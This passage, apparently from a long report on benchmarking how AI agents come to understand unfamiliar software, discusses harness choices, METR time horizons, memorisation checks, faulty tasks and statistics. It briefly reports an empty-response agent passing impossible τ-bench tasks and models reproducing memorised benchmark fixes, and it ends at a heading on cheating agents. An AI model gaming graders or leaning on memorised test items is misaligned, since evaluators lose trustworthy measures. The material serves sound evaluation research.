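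The comparison is useful for any benchmark with repeated tasks. A payment agent that remembers which line it edited last time will be fast if the same request comes back, but it will be as fast on a different request only if it remembers how the scheduler and labels work. Even understanding a rule isn't always enough. An Opus 5 agent assigning guests to rooms in a haunted inn knew which rooms were unsafe for each guest, but it filled the safe ones too early and had nowhere to put the last guest.

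### Did people learn better than the agents?

Li and colleagues report that the best human players reached higher peaks than any agent. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and Li and colleagues selected the one with the highest peak in that game, so the human figure of 84.3 doesn't describe one person. A peak chosen this way reflects luck as well as skill. The agents' peaks are averages over three runs, with no such selection.

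The agents scored higher on average, with Opus 5.5 at 61.0 and Opus 5 in Claude Code at 62.3, against 53.5 for the selected players. Every model except GPT-5 Mini had a higher peak and a higher average than the participants as a whole. The agents could also write programs, which the students were not allowed to do. In a game about predicting the outputs of a hidden machine, an agent solved equations with code, while the two best human players almost stopped testing the machine in their later attempts.

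Li and colleagues also argue that people explore more than agents. After a drop in score, the top three players reached a new personal best on their next attempt 33% of the time, against 22% for agents. But the human figure comes from only 39 drops, and Li and colleagues had selected these players for their high peak scores. The agents were Opus 5 with the six memory methods, including one that keeps nothing between attempts. The comparison left out the stronger agents in OpenCode and Claude Code. People also repeated their earlier actions less than agents did, which is better evidence that they varied their approach, but it doesn't show that this made them learn faster.

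### The same tools in a different form

In coding tasks, the form of the tools can matter even when they give access to the same information. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) had three models try to fix 65 real issues ten times with each of six sets of tools, for a total of 11,700 runs. One set was a command line alone. The others either added simple search and editing tools, plain-language search, a place to track hypotheses or a scratchpad, or replaced the command line with Python.

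Agents solved a similar share of issues with all six sets, but those that wrote Python took 41.6% fewer steps and used 56.3% fewer tokens. On a benchmark that counts steps, the same model would therefore appear much faster at understanding code just because each step did more. With the plain-language search, agents reached over 11% more of the files that seemed relevant, but also picked up more irrelevant material. This search was a second copy of the model running ordinary searches, so it found nothing that the command line couldn't.

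The simple search and editing tools made success more consistent. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest model, the chance that all nine attempts at an issue would succeed rose from 2.0% to 9.4%, a gain of about five of the 65 issues. The gains for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were at most about three percentage points.

The scratchpad and hypothesis tracker had little effect because they rarely changed how the models reasoned. Sapunov found that writing maps did help GPT-5.3-Codex, but Sapunov's agents had to fill in a detailed map at fixed intervals, whereas the scratchpad accepted any text. Getting an agent to write useful notes may matter more than giving it a place to write them.

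### A neutral harness or the provider's own?

ARC Prize originally ranked models only in a common harness. The Decoder reported at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence behind a system built for the task. An engineer who has seen a game can build a solution into the harness, which is how the Duke University harness mentioned earlier could succeed on one game and fail completely on another. A common harness also makes it easier to attribute score differences to the models.

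OpenAI objects that no test measures a model alone, because someone has to choose what the harness keeps. Treating every model alike can still favour some of them. In the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Fable, 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon. The list doesn't name the harness, but these scores are far above the Standard ones and presumably come from the Provider Adapter. If so, whether Anthropic or OpenAI comes first depends on the harness.

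Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepted part of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that are open to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he considers this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately because they "answer different evaluation questions".

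The Standard harness compares how well models learn the games when all of them have the same limited memory. It suits researchers who want to know whether new models learn faster than old ones. The score depends partly on how well a model chooses what to write down, which is a useful skill in itself. It doesn't show the most the model could achieve.

Testing with the provider's harness shows how well a customer could expect the model to do with the memory features its maker supplies, which would matter more to the payment company. The Next Web objects that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. But it also notes that the Provider Adapter uses documented features that any developer can turn on, so the score does reflect what customers can get if they use them.

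When each model runs in its provider's own harness, readers can't tell from the scores whether one company has a better model or a better memory system. On ARC-AGI-3, the leading models' scores in these harnesses are also now close together. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are within three points of one another on ARC Prize's list, but differ by up to 31 points in the Standard harness.

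## Should the agent be compared with a newcomer or with someone who knows the system?

An agent's score often means little without a human result to compare it with, and the choice of person can matter as much as the choice of harness. At the payment company, the engineer who wrote the retry code might change the schedule in half an hour. An equally skilled contractor who had never seen the 500 files might need five hours, most of it spent finding the scheduler and working out what the labels are for. An agent that takes two hours is slower than the engineer but faster than the contractor. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this ambiguity because everyone in its human baseline was playing for the first time, but software work is done by both newcomers and people who know the system.

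METR's time horizon, one of the most widely quoted comparisons between AI agents and people, uses newcomers as the human baseline. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds, and the longest take many hours. METR staff did the shortest tasks, and outside professionals with about five years of experience did most of the others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

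Each model tries each task about eight times, and the researchers fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

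The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they need to look up less. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on each one varies. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

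METR times people who know their field but not the particular system. On the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the method, explained that timing random people would reveal little because they don't do this work. METR therefore looks for people with reasonable expertise, and tries to keep the difficulty of acquiring that expertise out of the measure. A task's length includes the hour a contractor spends looking for the scheduler, but not the years they spent learning to program. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

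### Maintainers and contractors on the same issues

METR tested how much this matters on five real issues from one of its own repositories, one of which it split in two. The people who maintained the code had already fixed them, and METR had outside contractors try some of the same issues. Maintainers then graded the contractors' and models' solutions from 0 to 1, as if deciding whether to merge them. METR has both times for four of the six tasks:

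| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference | Average score of OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 0.88 |
| Half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 0.85 |
| Comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0 |
| Change to a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min | 0 |

Kwa and colleagues conclude that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the system. The lowest ratio is probably an underestimate, because the contractor's solution to the statistical issue scored only 0.25 and would have needed more work.

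Kwa and colleagues also report that the three models they tested did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, and about as well as the contractors' times would. For example, o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes. On the curve above, that gives an expected success rate on these four tasks of about 80% using the maintainers' times and about a third using the contractors'. Its average score was 0.43. This weakly supports using newcomers' times, because o1 did very well on two tasks and scored zero on the other two. Four tasks are too few to show that either group's times predict much about how a model will do on a single issue.

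The contractors and models also struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques in the code, and had to find out what DVC (a program for tracking data) was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer five minutes, yet the models didn't manage it once in about 30 runs.

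The difference greatly affects how to interpret a time horizon. Suppose newcomers take ten times as long as experts. A task that METR times at ten hours would then take an expert one hour, so a model with a ten-hour horizon would complete half of the tasks that take the expert an hour. If the payment company expected such a model to take over a full day of its engineer's work at a time, it would overestimate what the model can do by a factor of about ten.

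### Would agents improve if they had the missing context?

Samuel Albanie argued in a comment on METR's paper that the same difference could make horizons rise sharply. People benefit greatly from onboarding, when they learn a system before or during their first tasks. Albanie puts this benefit at roughly ten times, based on METR's experiment. Many long and valuable tasks require this knowledge, but METR designed its main tasks to need little of it. As benchmarks move to longer tasks, learning should therefore take up more of the human time.

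Models can read far faster than people, but they usually don't receive what an employee picks up over months, such as chat threads with other developers, emails, plans and records of earlier work. Albanie calls this unused information a "context overhang". For example, a newcomer might need nine hours to learn the payment system and one hour to make a change. If the company gives an agent notes containing everything the newcomer would have learned, the change becomes a one-hour task for the agent, but it still counts as ten hours on METR's scale. The model's measured horizon could rise tenfold without the model getting any better at programming. Albanie expected a sharp initial rise, followed by slower gains as each new source of information added less.

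Albanie set up a prediction market on METR's next doubling time. It seems to have resolved in favour of the forecast of faster growth after METR tested o3, whose 110-minute horizon was above the long-run trend. But METR's main tasks need little context, so o3's result supports the forecast but not the reason for it.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that agents will benefit from the missing information once they have it. Results from earlier sections are mixed. A short summary of a codebase's structure helped GPT-5 repair a broken chain of imports, but written overviews didn't help agents reach relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 also failed most CL-bench tasks with the whole document in its prompt. Current models may make better use of such material than these older ones. Some of the context may also never have been written down. For example, the engineer may know from experience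 that the bank's test server gives misleading answers on Mondays, but never have told anyone.

### Why the gap should shrink on longer tasks

Another reply to Albanie is that ratios from five-minute issues shouldn't carry over to long projects. A maintainer already has months of knowledge when making a five-minute fix, so a newcomer spends almost all their time catching up. On a project that takes an expert a month, a newcomer can learn while working. Even if learning the system added another month, the newcomer would take only twice as long as the expert.

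METR's four comparisons fit the idea of a fixed learning time surprisingly well. The contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainers, whether the maintainer needed 5 minutes or 20. If learning always added 80 minutes, a newcomer would take 17 times as long on a five-minute task but only 1.2 times as long on an eight-hour one. But learning time must grow with the task to some extent, because larger changes depend on more of the system. METR reports no contractor's time for the other two tasks, one of which took a maintainer nearly four hours and would have been the best test of how the gap changes.

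Albanie can be right that more long tasks require onboarding even if onboarding takes up a smaller share of each one. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the distinction may fade at a horizon of about a month, roughly when new employees start to become useful. An agent that could complete month-long tasks might be able to learn a company's systems as a new employee does.

A shrinking gap would also make horizons appear to grow faster when measured in expert time. Suppose learning always adds 80 minutes and a model's horizon, as measured by newcomers, doubles from two hours to four. An expert would need 40 minutes for the first task and 160 for the second, so the horizon would quadruple in expert time. Kwa and colleagues saw a difference in this direction. On their own tasks, the horizons of 2024 models doubled every 143 days. On SWE-bench Verified, where the human times are estimates for an engineer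 who has already spent a few hours with the codebase, they doubled about every 70 days. Kwa and colleagues think the estimates may be too low for the easiest issues in particular, which would also make horizons appear to grow faster.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. If METR had consistently timed people who were faster or slower than average, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28–47%. The stability of the doubling time depends on errors being similar for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have used stronger people for the harder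 tasks, which could change the doubling time. A gap between newcomers and experts that varies with task length could also change it.

### Tests, maintainers and the missing standards

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with expert developers on 18 issues from two large open-source projects that those developers worked on. The issues had taken the developers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude, which had a time horizon of about an hour, attempted each issue without seeing the developers' tests.

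The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 57%. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions for overall quality and found that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one still got the main functionality wrong. METR estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes to repair, about a third of the time an expert needed to do the whole job. METR's later review with actual maintainers also found a gap between passing tests and being ready to merge, though it was smaller for newer models.

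These results complicate the earlier finding that newcomers' times predict an agent's success better. For a model with a one-hour horizon, the curve predicts about 44% success on tasks that take experts 1.3 hours, but about 10% if newcomers would need ten times as long. The success rate measured by tests fits the prediction from experts' times, while the rate under quality review fits the one from newcomers' times. METR had also graded the issues from its own repository by review, so strict grading may explain part of the apparent effect of missing context.

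A newcomer has to learn a project's documentation and formatting standards. But METR believed that meeting them required no private information, because both projects were well documented and their developers communicated in public. If so, the agent had access to much of the context and still didn't meet the standards, which counts against Albanie's view that access is the main obstacle. However, METR used a simple harness and suggested that instructions written for each project might have helped.

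### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

By early 2026, models had become too good for METR's tasks to measure them well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. If nobody has been observed doing a task, it is less clear whose time the estimate represents. The task's designer may find it hard to imagine how long a newcomer would take to understand it.

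In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The choice of tasks also affects how fast horizons seem to grow. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models were quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. METR's update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one judgement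 task the article describes, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Missing context might explain the first result, since a skilled newcomer to METR could also struggle to design an evaluation that its staff would want. It is less likely to explain the second, because grading an argument doesn't require knowledge of a particular organisation.

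Models also look weaker when the comparison is with insiders. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80% success, horizons based on METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. A difference between newcomers' and employees' times could explain part of this gap, as could messier tasks and stricter standards. Naam converted scores on a different index into METR horizons instead of using METR's own measurements, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

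### What a time horizon says about comprehension

A rising horizon does not necessarily mean that agents understand unfamiliar structures better. METR's tasks are self-contained and need much less background than typical work within a large project, so a task can be long because there is a lot to do, even if there is little to learn. An agent that made fewer careless mistakes would get a longer horizon without understanding anything faster.

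METR does exclude long work that could be split among many people, which would be an even weaker test of comprehension. It doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, or a search for one fact in ten million words as a long task. The steps in its long tasks are supposed to depend on what the agent has already found out, as when each repair to a complex system reveals a new problem.

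Horizons are also a poor measure of speed. METR limits tokens and time, but within those limits an agent gets the same credit for understanding a system in five minutes as in five hours. The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AIs than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. One possible reason is that people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which makes a task longer without making it much harder for a model.

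A newcomer's time also partly reflects how hard the system is for a human to understand, which may be very different from how hard it is for an agent. The minutes a contractor spends finding out what DVC is make the task longer, but an agent that already has this information doesn't need them. The agent may instead miss a convention that the contractor picks up at a glance.

Individual tasks can show more about comprehension than the overall horizon does. In two of the hardest tasks for their length in the 2025 study, the agent had to work out a hidden function but had reason to test it sparingly, as in a game with hidden rules. In another task, agents could read a guide to an unfamiliar interface, but they typically guessed how the interface worked and opened the guide only after an error. Both observations concern models now well over a year old.

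Timing both newcomers and experts on the same tasks would make horizons more useful for this purpose, because the difference estimates how much of a task is learning the system. Adding comments to ten files took a contractor 93 minutes and a maintainer five, so about 95% of the contractor's time went on things the maintainer already knew or could do faster. Another task might take a newcomer 93 minutes and an expert 80, but METR's curve predicts the same chance of success on both. An agent that regularly did worse on tasks like the first would probably have more trouble understanding unfamiliar systems than doing the work.

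## How can such a benchmark be built and checked?

These benchmarks measure very little if the agent already knows the structure. Designers have five main ways to make a structure new to the agent, and each makes the benchmark less realistic, more expensive or usable for less time.

| Source of novelty | Realism | Cost | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private material, such as a company's own code | High | High | Until it leaks |
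| Public material newer than the model | High | Low, but it recurs with each generation of models | Months |
| Structures that a program generates | Low | Low once the program exists | Long, since the program can make more |
| Real material with altered rules | Fairly high | Moderate, because someone has to check that the altered version works | Fairly long, since the designer can alter it again |
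| Invented knowledge, such as the laws of a fictional country | Moderate | High | Until someone publishes it |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends using private material, as in GDPval, where experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the solutions. OpenAI acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Tessl's *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate* reports that SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from public, held-out and commercial codebases. OpenAI's later search for faulty tasks covered only the 731 public ones.

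Using material newer than the model is cheaper, and it can suggest how much of a model's score on older material comes from memory. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because the models might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws dating from June to August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores on that version of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so memory doesn't necessarily explain the whole drop. For codebases, a new release of an old project consists mostly of old code, so the designer needs projects that began after the model's training data ended, and these are often small.

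Sapunov's program can generate a fresh codebase for every test, so a model can't memorise any particular one. But the codebases all follow one architectural pattern, which a model trained on enough of them would learn.

Altering the rules keeps most of a real system intact, but the alteration has to change something the questions cover. If a model knows how payment systems usually prevent duplicate charges, renaming every variable in the payment system wouldn't hinder it, but changing the rule so that a charge gets a new label when the customer switches cards would. The test then also measures how readily the agent gives up a reasonable expectation.

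Benchmarks based on invented knowledge require the most writing. Experts spent about 20 hours on each of CL-bench's 500 contexts, or roughly 10,000 hours in total, which is five years of full-time work for one person. Once such material is public, it can end up in training data. OpenAI suggests protecting published tasks with passwords and marking them with canary strings, unique pieces of text that companies can use to filter the tasks out of training data.

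### What does the model already remember?

A tester can look for memorised material by questioning a model without showing it the codebase. OpenAI automated this for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received each task's description, the original human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to prompt the tested model for details of the task. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. Where replies contained the most, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't supplied the details itself. All three tested models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

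The published examples differ in how strongly they show memorization. Gemini received only a task's ID and recited the problem and the corrected line of code, which it could hardly have guessed. The GPT-5.2 example is weaker, because a good programmer could write most of the fix from the hint, which was that the program shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. But GPT-5.2 also checked for a missing password, as the real fix does, which suggests that it had seen that fix.

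Claude quoted a comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. That comment was in the code before the fix, so the example mainly shows that Claude remembered the codebase. On a bug-fixing benchmark, this matters less than remembering the solution, since the agent can read the old code anyway. But remembering the codebase would be just as damaging as remembering the solution if the benchmark is meant to use unfamiliar codebases.

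Questioning a model can reveal that it remembers something, but it can't rule out memory or measure how much memory raised the score. OpenAI has some further evidence that memory affects scores, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's researchers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the request didn't explicitly ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced it. Raghavendra and colleagues compared agents' submissions to SWE Atlas with the reference solutions and found no clear sign of leaks, but they checked only the refactoring and test-writing tasks, not the questions about codebases.

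SWE-bench Verified also has faulty tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 hadn't solved consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16% of the whole benchmark. In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the request, so a correct fix with any other name fails. In another, the tests check for three bugs, though the request describes only one.

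If 16% of the tasks are nearly impossible without inside knowledge, an agent without that knowledge should score at most about 84%. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 96.2%, so it must pass at least 63 of the 82 flawed tasks. Either the reviewers overestimated how serious the flaws were, or the model fills in details missing from the requests, using memory or a good sense of what maintainers tend to write.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and left the benchmark out of the coding results it published for GPT-6 Astra in September. The company had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision,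 judged 200 of them broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. A separate audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

OpenAI attributes the trouble to where the tasks come from. People write bug reports and tests while working together, often over long discussions, and these don't always form a self-contained task. OpenAI now calls for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

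### A worked example

To measure how quickly agents come to understand business software, a designer could buy 50 retired products of about 500 files each from software companies and alter one or two important rules in each product. In the payment system, the altered rule could be the new label when a customer switches cards. The designer also needs an accurate map of every codebase. A program can extract the import statements and record which functions call each other when the software runs. Engineers can then add links the program missed, such as calls to functions named in a settings file.

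The exploration budget should be small enough that choosing files matters, such as 40 actions for 500 files. A program that opens files at random should learn almost nothing within that budget. The agent should be told its budget, and each action should return a limited amount of text. Stopping separate runs after 10, 20 and 40 actions gives a learning curve.

To find out why agents fail, the designer runs each one in three conditions. The agent explores alone in the first, with the relevant files supplied in the second, and with those files plus a correct map of how they connect in the third. The map should contain only facts about the structure, not advice about the order of work. As a control, the designer could give the agent an equally long map of a different codebase in some runs, to check whether extra text alone changes how the agent works.

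When the exploration ends, the designer saves a copy of the run, takes away the agent's tools and asks it ten questions it hasn't seen before. An agent that had seen them earlier could have searched for the answers without learning the rest of the system. One question might be, "A charge fails, the customer switches cards, and the bank's reply to the next attempt gets lost. Will the bank refuse a third attempt as a duplicate?" The designer can find the right answer by running the software. The designer should also ask a model without the codebase the same questions, to measure how many can be guessed.

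The agent then continues from the saved copy, with its tools restored, and makes a change that depends on the same knowledge, such as the new retry schedule. The change needs only about 30 lines of code, which limits careless mistakes. Two engineers should solve the task independently before anyone uses it, and the tests should accept both solutions. This would catch many problems like the one with "get_annotation".

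The scores in this table are invented:

| Agent | Questions right after exploring alone | Change works: exploring alone | Change works: given the files | Change works: given the files and the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 30% | 70% | 76% |
| B | 35% | 30% | 36% | 76% |
| C | 80% | 30% | 34% | 36% |

An ordinary coding benchmark would report 30% for all three agents. Agent A is bad at exploring, since its score rises by 40 points when it is given the right files. Agent B gains little from the files but 40 points from the map, so it reads the right code without working out how the parts connect. Agent C answers most of the questions correctly but fails at the change even with a correct map, which suggests poor execution.

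The conditions don't perfectly isolate each skill. A list of the files that matter already reveals something about the structure, so part of A's gain could come from easier modelling. An agent might also ignore the map, so the designer should ask the questions in the third condition too. If agent C had the map and still got only half of them right, poor execution wouldn't be the only cause of its failures.

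Human newcomers should answer the same questions and make the same changes as the agents. They could pause to answer questions after one, two and four hours, which would give a learning curve to compare with the agents'. The results should include people who gave up, whom ARC-AGI-3's median leaves out. Testing three people per codebase for half a day each would take 75 working days, so the designer might have to test people on only some of the codebases.

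Finally, the designer publishes the harness, including the prompts, tools, memory settings, time limits and software versions. Shayanfar and colleagues distinguish the software that runs the agent from the software that sets up tasks and checks results, and both can change a score. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety also documented its hardware and tested its setup by reproducing a score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. The 50 codebases would stay private, except for a few samples that outsiders could inspect.

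### When is a lead real?

Even a carefully built benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks that it could have contained. If an agent solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 124 tasks and a 40% success rate, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/124), or 4.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 8.6 points in each direction. GPT-5.4's half-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 on SWE Atlas's 124 questions about codebases is about two attempts out of 372, so it is not evidence that either model is better.

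Each agent had three attempts at every question, which helps less than it seems to. Part of the variation comes from luck within a task and part from which tasks the benchmark happens to include. Repeating a task reduces only the first part. If *W* is the variation within tasks, *B* the variation between them and *k* the number of runs, then

SE = √((*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*)

If *B* is 0.15 and *W* is 0.09, as GPT-5.4's consistency on SWE Atlas roughly suggests, running each of 124 tasks three times instead of once reduces the standard error from 4.4 points to 3.8. Unlimited runs would only reduce it to 3.5. Repeated runs are still useful because they show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time.

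Treating repeated attempts as separate tasks makes a score look more precise than it is. Raghavendra and colleagues give GPT-5.4's overall score a margin of error of 3.3 points, which would be correct if all 852 attempts were independent. But the agent attempted each of 284 tasks three times, and often did equally well or badly on all three attempts. Accounting for this, the margin should be about 5 points.

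Questions about the same codebase aren't independent either, since an agent that misunderstands the scheduler will get several of them wrong. With *m* questions per codebase and a correlation of ρ between them, *n* questions carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, the 500 questions in the worked example are equivalent to about 179 independent ones. If the 500 were instead split across 20 codebases, with 25 questions on each, they would be equivalent to only 86, so it is better to add codebases than to add questions per codebase.

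Paired comparisons, in which both agents attempt the same tasks, can detect smaller differences with the same number of tasks. Suppose agent D solves 54 of 124 tasks and agent E solves 44. If they had attempted different sets of tasks, the difference of 8 percentage points would have a standard error of 6.2 points and could easily be due to chance. But suppose they attempted the same tasks, and D alone solved 15, E alone solved 5, and they had the same result on the other 104. Only the 20 tasks with different results help to decide which agent is better, and the standard error falls to 3.5 points. If the agents were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen about 4% of the time.

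Giving agents the same tasks saves many tasks when the differences between agents are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points, a benchmark would need about 1,500 tasks per agent if the agents did different tasks, but only about 500 if they did the same tasks and disagreed as often as D and E. Readers can do this calculation only if the benchmark publishes results for each task.

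In the worked example, each agent makes 50 changes per condition, so each of those scores has a standard error of 6 or 7 points. The 40-point gains are far too large to be due to chance, but agent B's 6-point gain from receiving the files might be.

### Does the score mean what it seems to mean?

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about the ability a test is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these benchmarks, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. More than a quarter included tasks chosen because the data were easy to get.

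These figures are approximate, because reviewers who examined the same papers agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.52). The review also stops at 2024, before most of the benchmarks for agents that explore appeared.

Several of the eight recommendations in Bean and colleagues apply directly to comprehension. One is to define the ability and measure its components separately, which is the purpose of the three conditions in the worked example. Another is to check whether unrelated demands affect the score. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required a specific output format, which can itself be hard for models. For example, every model Sapunov tested scored zero for design rules until he explained the form better.

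They also recommend studying why agents fail, because a benchmark has a problem if the reasons have little to do with the target ability. When Raghavendra and colleagues had a model sort the failures on SWE Atlas's questions, it attributed 46% of Claude models' failures to missing evidence from running the program. That is a weakness in investigating software, but less clearly a weakness in understanding it.

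*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a more practical tool, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist covers task validity (an agent can succeed if and only if it has the target ability), outcome validity (the grading correctly detects success) and how the benchmark reports its results.

They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and outcome validity in seven. All ten had shortcomings in their reporting. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. An agent that returned an empty response passed all of these and scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

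Any designer can run the same check. In the worked example, an agent that does nothing and one that guesses should both score close to zero. The checklist also includes an automatic solver to prove that each task is possible, a frozen copy of the environment, and a review of odd results in pilot runs. If agents solve the hard tasks but not the easy ones, the hard ones may contain a shortcut.

No single coding task can meet Zhu and colleagues' standard for task validity when the task is meant to measure comprehension, because an agent can fail despite understanding a system or pass without understanding it. Comparing an agent's scores with and without a correct map of the system comes closer, because the gain from the map depends much less on how careful the agent is than a single score does.

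Predictive validity is harder to establish. If comprehension scores are useful, agents with higher scores should do better when they later work in the same system. Comparing models is a poor test, because stronger models tend to be better at everything. Across the eight models that Raghavendra and colleagues ran in one simple harness, question scores and refactoring scores correlate at about 0.8. But Claude Opus 4.6 answered more than twice as many questions as Gemini 3.1 Pro (30.0% against 13.5%) and did no better at refactoring (29.6% against 34.0%). *ContextBench* likewise found that agents with better retrieval scores didn't reliably solve more issues.

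A better test would run the same agent ten times on the same codebase. Its exploration will go better in some runs than in others. If the change succeeds more often after runs with high question scores, neither the model's general ability nor the difficulty of the codebase can explain the link. Giving the agent a correct map provides stronger evidence, because the designer then changes what the agent knows instead of waiting for it to vary. Neither test shows that the scores predict performance on other kinds of systems. Shayanfar and colleagues cite earlier research in which improvements on one coding benchmark carried over to others only to a limited extent.

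### Agents that cheat

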